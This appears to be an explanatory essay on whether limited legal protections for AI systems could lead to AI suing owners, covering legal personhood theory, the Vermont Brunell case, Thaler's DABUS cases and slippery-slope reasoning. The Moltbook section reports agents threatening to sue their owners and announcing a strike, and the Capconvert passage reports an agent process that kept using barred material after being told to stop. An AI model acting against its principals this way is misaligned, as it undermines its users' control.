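# The slippery-slope objection to AI rights: would limited protections lead to claims against owners?

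## What would it take for an AI system to sue its owner?

The slippery-slope objection to AI rights is that giving artificial intelligence (AI) systems even modest legal protections would lead to stronger ones, until an AI system could sue the person or company that owns it. As with other slippery-slope arguments, people who make this objection may find the first step acceptable but oppose it because they think it makes an unacceptable later step more likely.

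The slippery-slope objection is that limited protections, which restrict how people may treat an AI system without giving it the full set of legal rights, would lead to AI systems suing their owners. Courts ordinarily hear lawsuits only from legal persons, which are entities that can hold legal rights or bear legal duties of their own. Human beings are natural persons from birth, while companies, states and similar bodies are juristic persons, which the law creates. AI systems are neither natural nor juristic persons. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that they are objects of the law, not subjects, everywhere that the law has ruled on the matter.

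To see how far apart the two steps are, suppose a subscriber has paid for the same assistant for six years. Its stored memory covers her work, her family's illnesses and a long-running argument about whether to move house. She cancels the service and deletes everything. Weeks later, a friend who had grown fond of the assistant files a civil complaint naming the assistant as plaintiff and the subscriber as defendant.

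A judge today would dismiss an AI system's suit against its owner for several independent reasons. A legislature could remove one of these obstacles and leave the others in place.

### A duty to the assistant

A civil suit requires the defendant to have breached a duty, and the subscriber has breached none. Her contract is with the business that runs the assistant, and deleting her account is an ordinary use of the service. If a legislature required ninety days' notice before anyone erased an assistant's long-term memory, deleting the account without notice would break the law, but it would not necessarily wrong the assistant.

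The standard analysis of legal rights comes from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld (1913), whose *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* pairs each legal position one party holds with a counterpart held by another. A right in the strict sense, called a claim right, exists only where somebody else owes the holder a duty. Much of what people call a right is weaker than that. In *Legal Personhood*, the legal philosopher Visa Kurki (2023) gives the example of Jane, who has a right to look at her neighbour's garden from her house, though the neighbour is free to put up a tall fence. Jane has permission to look, which Hohfeld called a privilege, but nobody owes her the view.

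Every claim right has a corresponding duty, but the holder of the claim may be someone other than the thing the duty protects. The ninety-day rule could be written in two ways. One makes early deletion an offence and lets a regulator fine whoever does it. The other gives the assistant a right to notice and lets a guardian, a human whom the court appoints to assert the interests of a party that cannot act for itself, sue in the assistant's name. Both versions require the same conduct from the subscriber, but only the second gives the assistant a claim that someone could bring to court. Under the first, she answers to the state, much as the owner of a protected old building does, and the assistant has no more of a legal claim than the building has.

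Kurki points out that in typical Western legal systems, welfare legislation protects animals from some forms of maltreatment, but the animals usually have no standing or access to compensation. An infant does have standing, so if someone injures her, a representative can sue in her name, and the wrongdoer may have to compensate her.

Philosophers of law disagree about whether the animal holds a claim right that it cannot enforce. Under the will theory, having a right means controlling someone else's duty, as a creditor does when he can demand repayment or waive the debt. A dog can do neither, so it has no claim right under this theory. The interest theory requires only that the duty serve the holder's interests. An animal that feels pain has interests, but whether an assistant does is an open question. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, adds the condition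 that, outside some special cases, people can owe duties only to beings of "ultimate value", which matter for their own sake. People can have duties concerning other things, but they don't owe those duties to them. This dispute matters less for the lawsuit than one might expect, because even a claim right under the interest theory doesn't by itself enable its holder to sue.

### Personhood, whole or in parts

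On what Kurki calls the orthodox view, a protective statute might turn whatever it protects into a legal person, because one common version of that view counts anything with a legal right or duty as a legal person. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* tests the idea with an imaginary Robot Welfare Act, which a legislature passes because people think that household robots feel pain. The act only prohibits certain gratuitous acts of cruelty. If the robots are of ultimate value, they have rights under the interest theory, and on the orthodox view those rights are enough to make them legal persons. Kurki doubts this result, because animals have similar rights today and slaves once had them, yet lawyers class both as nonpersons. On Kurki's account, the robots would probably be legal persons if nobody could own them any longer and the law treated an attempt to shut one down as attempted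 homicide.

Kurki instead proposes the bundle theory, which treats personhood, like ownership, as a collection of many separate entitlements and burdens, called incidents. The law can grant some and withhold others. Passive incidents require no skill, so infants have them. Active incidents involve performing legal acts, and adults of sound mind normally have both kinds. The table compares Kurki's list with what the deleted assistant's suit would need.

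| Incident of legal personhood | Does the assistant's suit need it? |
|---|---|
| Protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity | Some equivalent, such as a rule against deletion |
| Ability to benefit from special rights, such as those under a contract | Only if the claim rests on a contract |
| Ability to own property | Only for a remedy in money |
| Freedom from ownership by anyone else | No |
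| Standing in court | Yes |
| Victim status in criminal law | No |
| Ability to suffer harms that the law recognises | Yes |
| Ability to manage these entitlements without a representative | No, if a guardian can act |
| Legal responsibility | No |

Three of the nine incidents would be enough for an AI assistant to bring a suit that asks for no money, and the assistant could remain property. A legislature that wants to protect assistants but keep them out of court can therefore grant them a protection without granting them standing. Declining to call AI systems persons would be a weaker safeguard, because a statute could grant those three incidents without using the word.

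It is harder to predict how readily judges would respect such fine distinctions. Alexander and colleagues describe a binary division between subjects and objects as fundamental to most legal systems, and they quote a New York judge who in 2015 called the sorting "all-or-nothing". However, the former federal judge Katherine Forrest (2024), in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, argues that the United States has never had a single definition of a person, and that those inside the category have held more or fewer rights depending on the period and on prejudice. The law of slavery supports this graded reading, since slaves in the antebellum United States were nonpersons for most purposes, yet the state could prosecute them and they could appeal their convictions. *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (Mocanu, 2022) combines the bundle theory with the idea of partial legal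 capacity to work out a graded status for AI.

A statute's wording can also suggest broader rights than the law actually gives. A Virginia statute gives small delivery robots on pavements "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", and it also gives rights to bicycles. Kurki suggests that such phrases may be drafting shorthand for applying existing traffic rules without writing them out again. If a driver crushed one of the robots, any compensation would presumably go to its owner.

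### Capacity, standing and permission to sue

Capacity to sue is the legal ability to appear in court as a party, directly or through a representative. An infant can be a party to a lawsuit over a contract but, unlike an adult, can't decide whether to bring one. An AI system would need only the kind of capacity an infant has. This capacity doesn't depend on skill, since even a newborn who can't speak has it. A system that drafts flawless pleadings would therefore still lack capacity until a rule of law conferred it.

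Naming an AI assistant as the plaintiff does not give it standing to sue. American courts have heard cases with objects in their titles, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), but the casks had no standing. As Alexander and colleagues explain, these suits let a court decide who may have the objects when the owner is absent or unknown.

A court will hear a party's case only if the party has standing, which requires a link to an injury. In the case of the deleted assistant, it is unclear what was injured. The underlying model is intact and is answering other customers. The memory is gone, but a file of notes is not obviously a plaintiff. If the plaintiff is the model and memory together, it no longer exists, and an assistant leaves no estate to carry on its claim. Alexander and colleagues consider treating future systems as persons, but only those that are "suitably individuated".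 A statute would have to define what counts as one assistant and make the loss of its memory a harm to it. Without such a statute, a court would look for a loss to some human or company, as with the crushed delivery robot.

Someone also needs legal permission to bring the case. Legislatures often let only the state enforce a statute, but some statutes include a private right of action, a provision that lets private parties sue as well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, has both criminal penalties and a civil right of action for those who suffer qualifying damage, according to the Ropes & Gray law firm briefing *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Without the civil provision, the act would forbid the same intrusions, but only prosecutors could enforce it. Someone drafting a limited protection for AI systems could block most private suits by leaving out a private right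 of action. Some might still proceed, because American courts have sometimes inferred a right to sue from a statute that doesn't mention one, though they now rarely do.

### A guardian and a remedy

The assistant's guardian would have an unusual job, and the obvious candidates are poorly suited to it. The business that runs the assistant knows the most about it but may end up as a defendant. The friend who filed the complaint is fond of the assistant but has few other qualifications. Any guardian would have to decide what is good for the assistant, and asking it might not help much, since its answers depend on how its developer trained it and perhaps on what the last user typed.

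The assistant would also need to be able to own any damages it won. Investment banks already use AI systems to trade stock, and *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* describes the usual arrangement, in which the system trades in the bank's name and has no funds separate from the bank's. If an assistant in that position sued its owner and won, the money would go straight back to the owner. Roman law had an intermediate arrangement called the *peculium*, a fund with which a slave could do business, but the master held title to whatever the slave acquired and could end the arrangement at will. To benefit from damages, the assistant would need property of its own that its owner could not take back. Control of a company might provide such property, according to an argument by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern.

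A court order, unlike damages, would not require the AI system to have a bank account. A judge could order the business to restore the system's memory from a backup, or forbid a deletion that has not yet happened. If legislatures ever allow AI systems to sue, such orders seem more likely than damages because they would require less new law.

### Which owner?

The complaint treats the subscriber as the assistant's owner, but she pays for access, and what she has is mostly a contract. A laboratory typically owns the model, and a business licenses it, builds a product around it and keeps the memory on its servers. If "owner" means whoever legally controls an AI system, all three qualify to some degree, because the subscriber can ask for deletion, the business can carry out the request or keep a copy, and the laboratory can retire the model for every customer.

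The defendant under a protective rule would depend on what the rule protected. A notice period before deletion would bind the subscriber, a duty to keep backups would bind the business, and a ban on retiring models would bind the laboratory. Of these rules, only the notice period could lead to an assistant suing the person who uses it. In many disputes, the user and the assistant might want the same outcome. If the business wiped the assistant's memory by mistake, the subscriber could sue for her own loss under her own contract, and nobody would need to decide whether the assistant had a claim.

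### Whom courts hold responsible now

Courts already have to decide which person or company is responsible for an AI system, though so far mainly when someone objects to what the system has done. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store, then sued under the anti-hacking act in November 2025. A district court granted Amazon an injunction in March 2026, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, lifted it on 4 August.

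The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges therefore had to decide whether Perplexity or the user had gained access. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received navigation instructions in return, but only the user's own browser communicated with Amazon, so the judges concluded that the user had gained access. In September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court had left the ruling in place after Amazon challenged it.

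The journalist Mike Masnick (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit* that the hard part is working out which person did the accessing. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns its clients that, had the product been built differently, the answer might have been the developer. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs.

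A week earlier, in *Capconvert v. Brown*, a federal magistrate judge in California had also declined to treat a man's actions as separate from his software's. Capconvert, a marketing agency, accused its former employee Benjamin Brown of using its confidential information to build a competitor. It obtained a temporary order that barred him from using any AI agents developed with that material. The agents continued to use the material. Brown said that he had told his agent to stop working and disable its scheduled jobs, and that only a background process had kept running. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), the judge found that the distinction between Brown's actions and his agent's "rings hollow". The order expressly mentioned AI agents, so the decision settles less about agents in general than that phrase might suggest.

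Both rulings identify who is responsible for what an AI system does, which is a separate question from whether anyone can wrong an AI system. An infant, for example, is not responsible for her actions but can still be a plaintiff. A legislature could let a guardian sue on behalf of the deleted assistant without overturning either decision. The Ninth Circuit was interpreting the word "whoever" in one statute, and a new statute could define its plaintiffs differently, unless a personhood ban (a law declaring that AI systems are not legal persons) prevented it.

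## Has anyone gone to court in the name of an AI system?

At least one person has. In March 2026 a Vermont man asked a court to protect four entities that he believed existed inside OpenAI's software, and a judge refused the same day. A few weeks earlier, there were reports that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, had sued a human, but there is little evidence about that filing. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler brought the best-known series of cases on the legal status of AI. He wanted the courts to recognise his AI systems as an inventor and an author, but he sought the resulting rights for himself.

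### Four entities in Vermont

On 4 March 2026 Seth Brunell filed three emergency motions against OpenAI in a Vermont state court. He wanted a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue before a full hearing, to stop the company from altering its large language model, and he wanted it granted before OpenAI could respond. Brunell claimed to have identified four entities in the software, named Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, and he expected the planned changes to harm or destroy them. He offered chat logs as evidence and presented himself as the entities' guardian.

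Judge Daniel Richardson denied the motions that evening. His decision for the Vermont Superior Court, *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026), separates Brunell's own losses from those of the entities. Brunell said he would lose contact with them and that the changes would disrupt a stream of income. Richardson treated access to OpenAI's platform as a matter of contract and noted that there was no evidence of what the income was. In any case, a court can compensate someone for lost income later, so losing it doesn't justify an emergency order.

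Vermont's rules require the person applying for the order to face immediate and irreparable harm themselves. Brunell did not meet this test, because money could repair the loss he claimed for himself, and by his own account the irreparable loss was someone else's.

Richardson then turned to the claims that Brunell wanted to make for the entities. Even setting aside whether the chat logs showed that any autonomous entities existed, he wrote, the motion skipped several steps. It presumed that:

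- the entities are autonomous beings;
- they have free will;
- they have rights that would override OpenAI's right to control its software and business platform;
- they have the capacity to make Brunell their representative;
- Brunell has the legal right to make a claim on their behalf.

Free will is surprising on this list, because courts don't ask whether an infant or a company has it before hearing a case. It may have seemed relevant because no court had appointed Brunell, so any authority he had could only have come from the entities themselves. If a statute let a court appoint a guardian for an AI system, the system would not need to choose its own representative, and the question of free will might never come up.

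Richardson gave another reason for denying the motions, which would apply even if the court overlooked all five assumptions. Brunell "is not a licensed attorney" and wanted to bring claims for "someone/something else". Non-lawyers generally cannot represent other people in court, but the motions would have failed even with a lawyer, because the precedents Richardson cited concern standing and bar a litigant from raising another person's legal rights in his own case. A guardian who sues in an infant's name avoids this problem, but Richardson found no legal relationship between Brunell and the entities.

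The decision is narrow. Richardson ruled only on the emergency motions, and he neither held nor needed to hold that AI systems can never have rights. He said the court would hold a hearing on a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order, once Brunell had formally delivered the court papers to OpenAI. A trial judge's order of this kind also doesn't bind other courts.

Brunell sued even though no law protected AI systems. People can file hopeless claims whatever the law says, as some have in the names of animals, so refusing to protect AI systems would not stop such filings. A limited protection could affect how far a claim gets. But even if Vermont had required developers to preserve a model before altering it, Brunell would still have had to show that OpenAI owed that duty to the entities.

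### The Moltbook lawsuit

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026. It is a Reddit-like social network where AI agents are supposed to write the posts and humans only watch. A person sets up an agent, usually gives it a personality, and directs it to join. The "owner" in the disputes that followed was therefore the agent's user, whereas Brunell sued a developer.

Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents threatening to sue their owners. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* reported one post announcing that an agent had "filed a lawsuit" over unpaid overtime and emotional distress. The agent complained that it had to debug code around the clock without a "molt day" off and that its owner had called its code "verbose". It also claimed to have hired an AI lawyer. These posts don't establish that anyone filed a case in court.

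People could also bet on whether an agent would sue. Polymarket is a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 45 cents implies a probability of about 45%. One of its contracts asked whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human by 28 February. The rules, which the market-tracking site Struct reproduces, required much less than a viable lawsuit:

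- A filing in any United States court counted, even if a judge later dismissed it for lack of standing or legal capacity.
- The court did not have to recognise the agent as a legal person.
- A human or a company could file on the agent's behalf, provided that the papers clearly identified the agent as the plaintiff or the real party in interest.
- The defendant had to be a natural person.
- A human posing as an agent did not count, and neither did a demand letter or an arbitration claim.

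Brunell's case would not have qualified even if he had filed it a week earlier, because his four entities had no connection to Moltbook and he sued a company.

The odds rose quickly. Yellow's *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* reported a price of nearly 45 cents soon after the site's launch, and on 1 February Wallstreetcn's *How far is it from AI agents suing humans?* (2026) reported that the implied probability had at one point reached 100%. The price must have fallen again, or traders must have doubted that anything had settled the question. In Bittner and Yelin (2026), a law and privacy podcast episode dated 12 February, the lawyer Ben Yelin still described a suit as a possibility and gave the market's odds as "more likely than not".

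By then, what looked like a lawsuit by an agent against a human had appeared. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook*, an article on a legal technology site, showed the document and dismissed it as a "stunt" because an agent is neither a person nor a company. The article did not discuss which court had received the document, who the parties were or what they claimed, so it is unclear who filed it, if anyone did, and what became of the case.

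In the last trades that Struct lists for the market, "Yes" contracts cost 99.9 cents and "No" contracts cost 0.1 cents. These prices show that traders were almost certain Polymarket would settle on "Yes", but they don't confirm that it did. About 1,400 traders had taken part, and trading volume was $663,000.

A "Yes" would be weak evidence that AI systems can sue. The contract paid out if a claim was filed, so anyone who held enough of it could profit by paying a court fee and filing one with no chance of success. There is no evidence that a trader did this, but the incentive makes the market a poor measure of what AI agents do by themselves.

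The posts threatening lawsuits are weak evidence too, because humans shaped many of them. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, had gained access to users' credentials and could edit any post. Nagli said nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. The site claimed more than 1.6 million agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, and Nagli had told his own agent to register a million accounts.

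In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to distinguish agents from humans. Agents built on OpenClaw, the software behind many Moltbook accounts, become active at regular intervals, and a human prompt disrupts that pattern. Li concluded that the viral stories about conscious or hostile agents were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

Even an agent that posted without help might only have been following instructions. Astral Codex Ten's post *Moltbook* collected the four prompts that owners had made public, and most were some version of "go viral" or "post something provocative". An agent with such a prompt could easily produce a legal threat, since its training data contains a lot of science fiction about rebellious machines. The post acknowledges that four examples are too few to describe the whole site.

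Astral Codex Ten suggested judging such posts by their causes and effects, which avoids having to decide whether the agents mean what they write. For the overtime complaint, that would involve checking whether the agent had been debugging code all night and whether it then did anything about it. Moltbook's agents did poorly on the second test, founding religions and announcing a strike but then mostly abandoning their projects. A lawsuit needs more persistence, because someone must serve papers, meet deadlines and attend hearings for months. Astral Codex Ten attributed the lack of follow-through to agents being able to complete only short tasks at the time, and expected this limit to be temporary. If so, an agent may eventually be able to pursue a case from start to finish, but it would still need a court willing to hear it.

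### Thaler's inventor and author

Stephen Thaler's cases have gone much further through the courts, but they concern whether an AI system can be named as an inventor. Thaler built an AI system called DABUS and credits it with two inventions, a food container and a flashing emergency light. From 2018 he applied for patents in many countries and named DABUS as the inventor. He argued that the patents should belong to him, not to DABUS, because he owned the machine.

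In the United States, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against Thaler in August 2022. The Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual", which the judges took to mean a human being, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal the following April. In December 2023, the United Kingdom's Supreme Court also ruled that an inventor must be a natural person, and it rejected Thaler's claim to ownership. He had argued that whoever owns a thing also owns what it produces, as the owner of a cow owns her calf, but the court held that this principle does not extend to inventions.

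Thaler had some success elsewhere. An Australian judge accepted in 2021 that DABUS could be an inventor, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2022. South Africa granted a patent that lists DABUS as the inventor, although its patent office does not check whether applications meet the substantive requirements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed a compromise in 2024 that let Thaler name himself as the inventor and mention that he had used DABUS.

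The copyright case followed a similar course. Thaler tried to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing another of his systems as the author and himself as the owner. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that American copyright law requires a human author, partly because copyright belongs first to the author and a machine cannot own property. Other provisions, such as the rule that ties a copyright's length to the author's lifetime, also make little sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 2 March 2026, two days before Brunell filed his motions. Its refusal left the ruling in place without endorsing the reasoning.

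Thaler brought these cases in his own name, so he needed no guardian, and nobody had to decide whether DABUS could appear in court. If he had won all of them, DABUS would have been named as the inventor on more patents, but Thaler would have owned them. The South African patent, for example, recognises DABUS in a role that the law elsewhere reserves for humans, but gives it nothing that it could enforce against Thaler or anyone else.

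Humans brought the Vermont case and all of Thaler's, and they lost the main American and British rulings because they did not meet the requirements of existing law. Brunell had no standing to raise the entities' claims and no irreparable harm of his own, and Thaler's systems did not meet the legal definitions of an inventor or an author. The outcome of the Moltbook filing is unknown. An opponent of AI rights could accept all of this and still object to limited protections, because the slippery-slope objection concerns what would happen after a legislature began to change those requirements.

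## When is a slippery-slope argument a good argument?

Suppose a legislator wants to require ninety days' notice before anyone erases an AI assistant's memory, but strongly opposes letting assistants sue. Her vote on the notice period should depend partly on what others would do after it became law. Later legislators might add a right to sue, or judges might find one in the statute, and she might not be able to stop them.

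In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh breaks the decision whether to support a first step into three questions: how much the person deciding likes that step, how much they dislike the feared outcome, and how likely the step is to lead others to support that outcome.

Logic textbooks often treat slippery-slope arguments as fallacies, but *What's Wrong with Slippery Slope Arguments?* compared textbooks and found that they disagree about what the error is. Part of the confusion is that people use the name for different arguments. In the logical form, there is no principled place to stop between the first step and the feared outcome, so anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. In the causal form, the first step changes the conditions in which people make later decisions. Real arguments often mix the two. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*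 (2003), by the economists Rizzo and Whitman, reports that the philosopher Douglas Walton's *Slippery Slope Arguments* (1992) has a separate category for the mixture.

### No principled place to stop

The logical form of a slippery-slope argument resembles an ancient puzzle called the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand still leaves a heap. If that is always true, someone could keep removing grains until only one was left, and that grain would still be a heap.

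Rizzo and Whitman show how a court could reason in the same way. Cases could be scored from 0, the clearest case for doing nothing, to 1, the clearest case for acting. If judges treat two cases as similar when their scores are less than 0.1 apart, they could act in a case at 0.95, follow that precedent in a case at 0.9, then follow the new precedent in one at 0.85. After 17 such steps, they would act in a case at 0.1, close to the clearest case for doing nothing. They wrongly assume that if each case is similar to the next, the first must be similar to the last. An orange is like a banana because both are fruit, and a banana is like a cigar because of its shape, but an orange is not like a cigar.

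The standard objection to slippery-slope arguments is that people can draw a line even where there is no natural boundary. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is somewhat arbitrary, since driving at 31 is hardly more dangerous, but that hasn't led to the end of speed limits. Volokh repeats a quip, which he attributes second-hand to the English legal historian Frederic Maitland, that making such an argument means rejecting a sound decision today "for fear of having to draw a sound distinction tomorrow".

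Even if a line is sound, other people may not keep to it. Volokh cites the philosopher Bernard Williams, who pointed out that a distinction can be reasonable in itself and still fail to hold once a policy depends on it. Any of the judges in Rizzo and Whitman's example could stop the slide by looking at the whole series of cases, but each has only one case to decide, and checking the series takes time.

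This reply turns the logical argument into a prediction about how people will behave. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* does the same with the argument that recognising same-sex marriage will lead to recognising polygamy. It treats the argument as psychological, because people can tell the two apart and might still go from accepting one to accepting the other. The philosopher Hugh LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, also concentrates on causal arguments, partly because fully answering the logical ones would not stop people from sliding in practice.

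### The first step changes what happens next

Rizzo and Whitman's examples include price controls. A government caps the retail price of milk, so farmers produce less of it. Consumers who can't find milk then vote for caps on the farmers' costs, including the price of cows. The shortage gives voters a new reason to want the second cap, even if they don't believe the two caps are the same in principle.

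A common objection to causal arguments is that people who can stop now will also be able to stop later. Rizzo and Whitman call this the automaton objection, because slippery-slope arguments seem to treat future decision-makers as machines that can't help doing the wrong thing. Volokh answers that the people who would have to stop later are not the ones who want to stop now. The legislator in the example has only one vote, and her colleagues may not want to reject lawsuits by AI systems even if they can.

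A second objection is that there is nothing special about the argument, because if the feared outcome is bad enough, the first step was never a good idea. This is largely right. A causal slippery-slope argument is an ordinary argument about consequences that depend on other people's decisions, so it needs evidence about those decisions.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Slippery Slopes* (1985) that every slippery-slope argument depends on a prediction that the first step will make the bad outcome more likely. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, summarises the article and gives the example of the United States government's power to tax incomes, which in theory would allow a tax of 100%. That is no reason to oppose income tax, because a government has no incentive to wreck its own economy. Schauer thought many slippery-slope claims were "widely exaggerated".

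David Enoch (2001) argues in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* that slippery slopes exist because people are bad at making distinctions and keeping to them. If so, they will also be bad at telling good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones, and using the good ones will lead them to accept the bad ones too. Enoch concludes, by a slippery-slope argument of his own, that people should not use such arguments at all. Volokh agrees that a bare warning about a slippery slope deserves its bad reputation, but he thinks listeners can judge the argument properly once someone explains how the slide would happen. Volokh's response seems better than Enoch's, since legislators will have to predict each other's behaviour whether or not they call it a slippery-slope argument.

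### How one decision leads to another

Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. He lists six ways this could happen and finds only two fairly plausible, both of which involve registration making confiscation easier to carry out. The general mechanisms below are therefore possibilities to check in each case, and several may be absent.

**Lowered costs.** A first step can make the next one cheaper. Volokh imagines a city considering street cameras, where 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want basic cameras, and 60% want cameras with face recognition and permanent archives. But 30% of each pro-camera group thinks the cameras cost too much. An immediate vote on the full system fails with 42%, while a vote on basic cameras passes with 56%. Once the basic cameras are installed, the cost objection disappears, and face recognition passes with 60%. Nobody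 has changed their mind about surveillance, but the people who wanted only basic cameras have helped bring about the system they opposed.

A law can change attitudes because people often treat the law as evidence of what is right or true. Someone who knows nothing about peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, may reasonably take the ban on it as a sign that it is dangerous. Volokh expects this effect to be stronger when people have no firm views and the subject seems to need expertise, as the question of whether AI systems have interests does.

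Judges can draw similar conclusions from legislation. In *Baker v. State* (1999), Vermont defended its marriage law partly by arguing that children benefit from having male and female role models. The state's supreme court replied that the legislature had already contradicted this argument by removing the barriers to adoption by same-sex couples. The court required the state to give these couples most of the benefits of marriage. Five years earlier, a Kentucky newspaper had dismissed as "arrant nonsense" the idea that a hate-crime law would lead to gay marriage.

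Many people think Vermont's change was good. This is a difficulty for anyone who fears a change in attitudes, because the people who later accept the feared outcome may have learned something. Volokh notes that people can disagree about whether such a change is learning or desensitisation. He suggests that someone who opposes the outcome may still have reason to take the first step if she doubts her own judgment and expects that whatever persuades others would persuade her too.

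**Tolerance of small changes.** Voters and legislators have limited time, so they pay little attention to minor proposals. Volokh's example is a ban on .50-calibre rifles, which few people own. Most voters wouldn't care, and anyone who fought hard against the ban might look like an extremist. A series of such bans could add up to something voters would have rejected as a single proposal. Small steps can also be harder to pass than one large step. Volokh points out that if some people resist every tax rise, however small, raising a tax from 20% to 40% may be easier in one political fight than in ten.

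**Shifts in political power.** A law can change how many people support the next one. Suppose half of voters own guns, and 20% of owners and 75% of non-owners support a handgun ban. Overall support is 47.5%, so the ban fails. The legislature instead requires expensive safety training for new buyers, and gun ownership among voters gradually falls to 40%. Even if neither group's views change, support for a ban rises to 53%. A law can also create an organised interest group. If a country legalised marijuana but banned advertising for it, the new industry would have money and a reason to lobby against the advertising ban.

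One law can make the next more likely through political momentum, because legislators don't know exactly how powerful a lobby is and treat its latest win or loss as evidence. In May 1991 the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun control measure that the National Rifle Association (NRA) opposed. Charles Schumer, then a congressman, declared that the NRA's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. The NRA had the same members and money as before, but it looked easier to beat. But that October the House voted 247 to 177 against adding a ban on 13 models of assault weapon to a crime bill, and a gun lobbyist cited the vote as proof that the lobby still had clout. Congress passed an assault weapons ban in 1994, so momentum seems real but unreliable.

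**Precedent.** Lower courts must follow the reasoning of higher ones, and judges who don't have to extend a ruling may still do so because they want to treat similar people alike. Volokh thinks this happened in the Netherlands. Dutch courts first declined to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients die, then extended this to patients whose suffering was unbearable but whose illness was not terminal, and later to mental suffering. In 1994 the Dutch Supreme Court considered the case of a doctor who had helped a fifty-year-old woman die. Her anguish came partly from the deaths of her two sons. The court held that the test was whether the suffering was irreversible, whatever its source. It convicted the doctor for neglecting procedural safeguards but imposed no punishment. The earlier decisions did not require the judges to go this far, but each one made it harder to justify treating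 the next patient differently.

Each mechanism has a counterpart that makes a slide less likely. Gun registration might energise gun owners, or it might work so badly that voters lose interest in gun control. Identifying a mechanism therefore shows how a slide could happen, but not how likely it is.

### How likely is the whole slide?

Suppose a legislature passes a limited protection for AI systems, and five more things must then happen before an AI system can sue its owner. The probabilities below are made up to show the method.

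| Later step | Probability if all earlier steps have happened | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.096 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.048 |

None of the steps looks far-fetched, but the probability of all five is below 5%. A story with many plausible steps can easily seem more likely than it is. However, using today's level of support for every step would make the total too low, because each step's probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. For example, few legislators today may want to give AI systems standing in court, but more might want to after several years of other protections.

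The decision depends on how much the first protection raises the probability that AI systems gain the power to sue. That increase is less than 0.048 if they might gain the power even after the legislature rejected the protection. Suppose the probability of their gaining it after a rejection is 0.03, and that 0.048 covers every way of reaching the outcome once the protection is law. The protection then raises the probability by 0.018.

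The legislator should reject the protection, on these grounds alone, if

(probability with the first step − probability without it) × loss from the feared outcome > benefit of the first step.

Dividing 1 by 0.018 gives about 56, so the loss would have to be more than about 56 times the benefit she gives up. If she forgot to subtract the baseline of 0.03 and used 0.048, she would get about 21, and the slippery-slope argument would look more than twice as strong as it is.

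Even with a ratio of 56, the objection can still hold if the first step does hardly any good, because a small chance of serious harm can then outweigh the benefit. Volokh says this about gun registration, which seems to have only modest effects on crime, so a gun owner could reasonably oppose it even if confiscation were unlikely. An opponent of AI protections could likewise argue that a particular protection has almost no benefit, though she would then be objecting to the protection itself as well as to what it might lead to.

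Estimating the baseline is difficult even after the event. In 1993 an official of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, said there was no "slippery slope" from its concern about children's access to cigarette machines to a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000 the commission banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. Princeton might have passed the ban anyway, because attitudes to smoking were changing across the country, even though the sequence looks like a slippery slope. Volokh avoided building his article on case studies for this reason.

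Cases where no slide happened are equally hard to learn from. Rizzo and Whitman point out that a persuasive warning can stop people from taking the first step, and then nobody finds out whether the warning was correct.

### Several routes to the same outcome

A critic might object that the table covers only one route to a lawsuit. Suppose there are three independent routes, each with a probability of 0.048. The probability that none leads to a lawsuit is 0.952³, or about 0.863, so the probability that at least one does is about 0.137. With the same baseline of 0.03, the increase is 0.107, and the loss has to be only about nine times the benefit. Refuting one version of a slippery-slope argument may therefore address only a small part of the risk.

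The calculation assumes that the routes are independent, and they often aren't. If all three required the same supreme court to overturn the same decision, and there were a 5% chance of that, the chance that at least one succeeds could not exceed 5%. The calculation should also include only routes that the first step opens. If an AI system could already reach court by one of them, that route belongs in the baseline.

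### When refusing makes the outcome more likely

The baseline is the probability of the feared outcome if the legislature refuses the first step, and refusing can change that probability. Volokh mentions that voters who see opponents as obstinate may turn against them and support something more extreme. Politicians often use this to argue for compromise, for example by urging gun owners to accept a modest control now so that an angry public doesn't demand a ban later.

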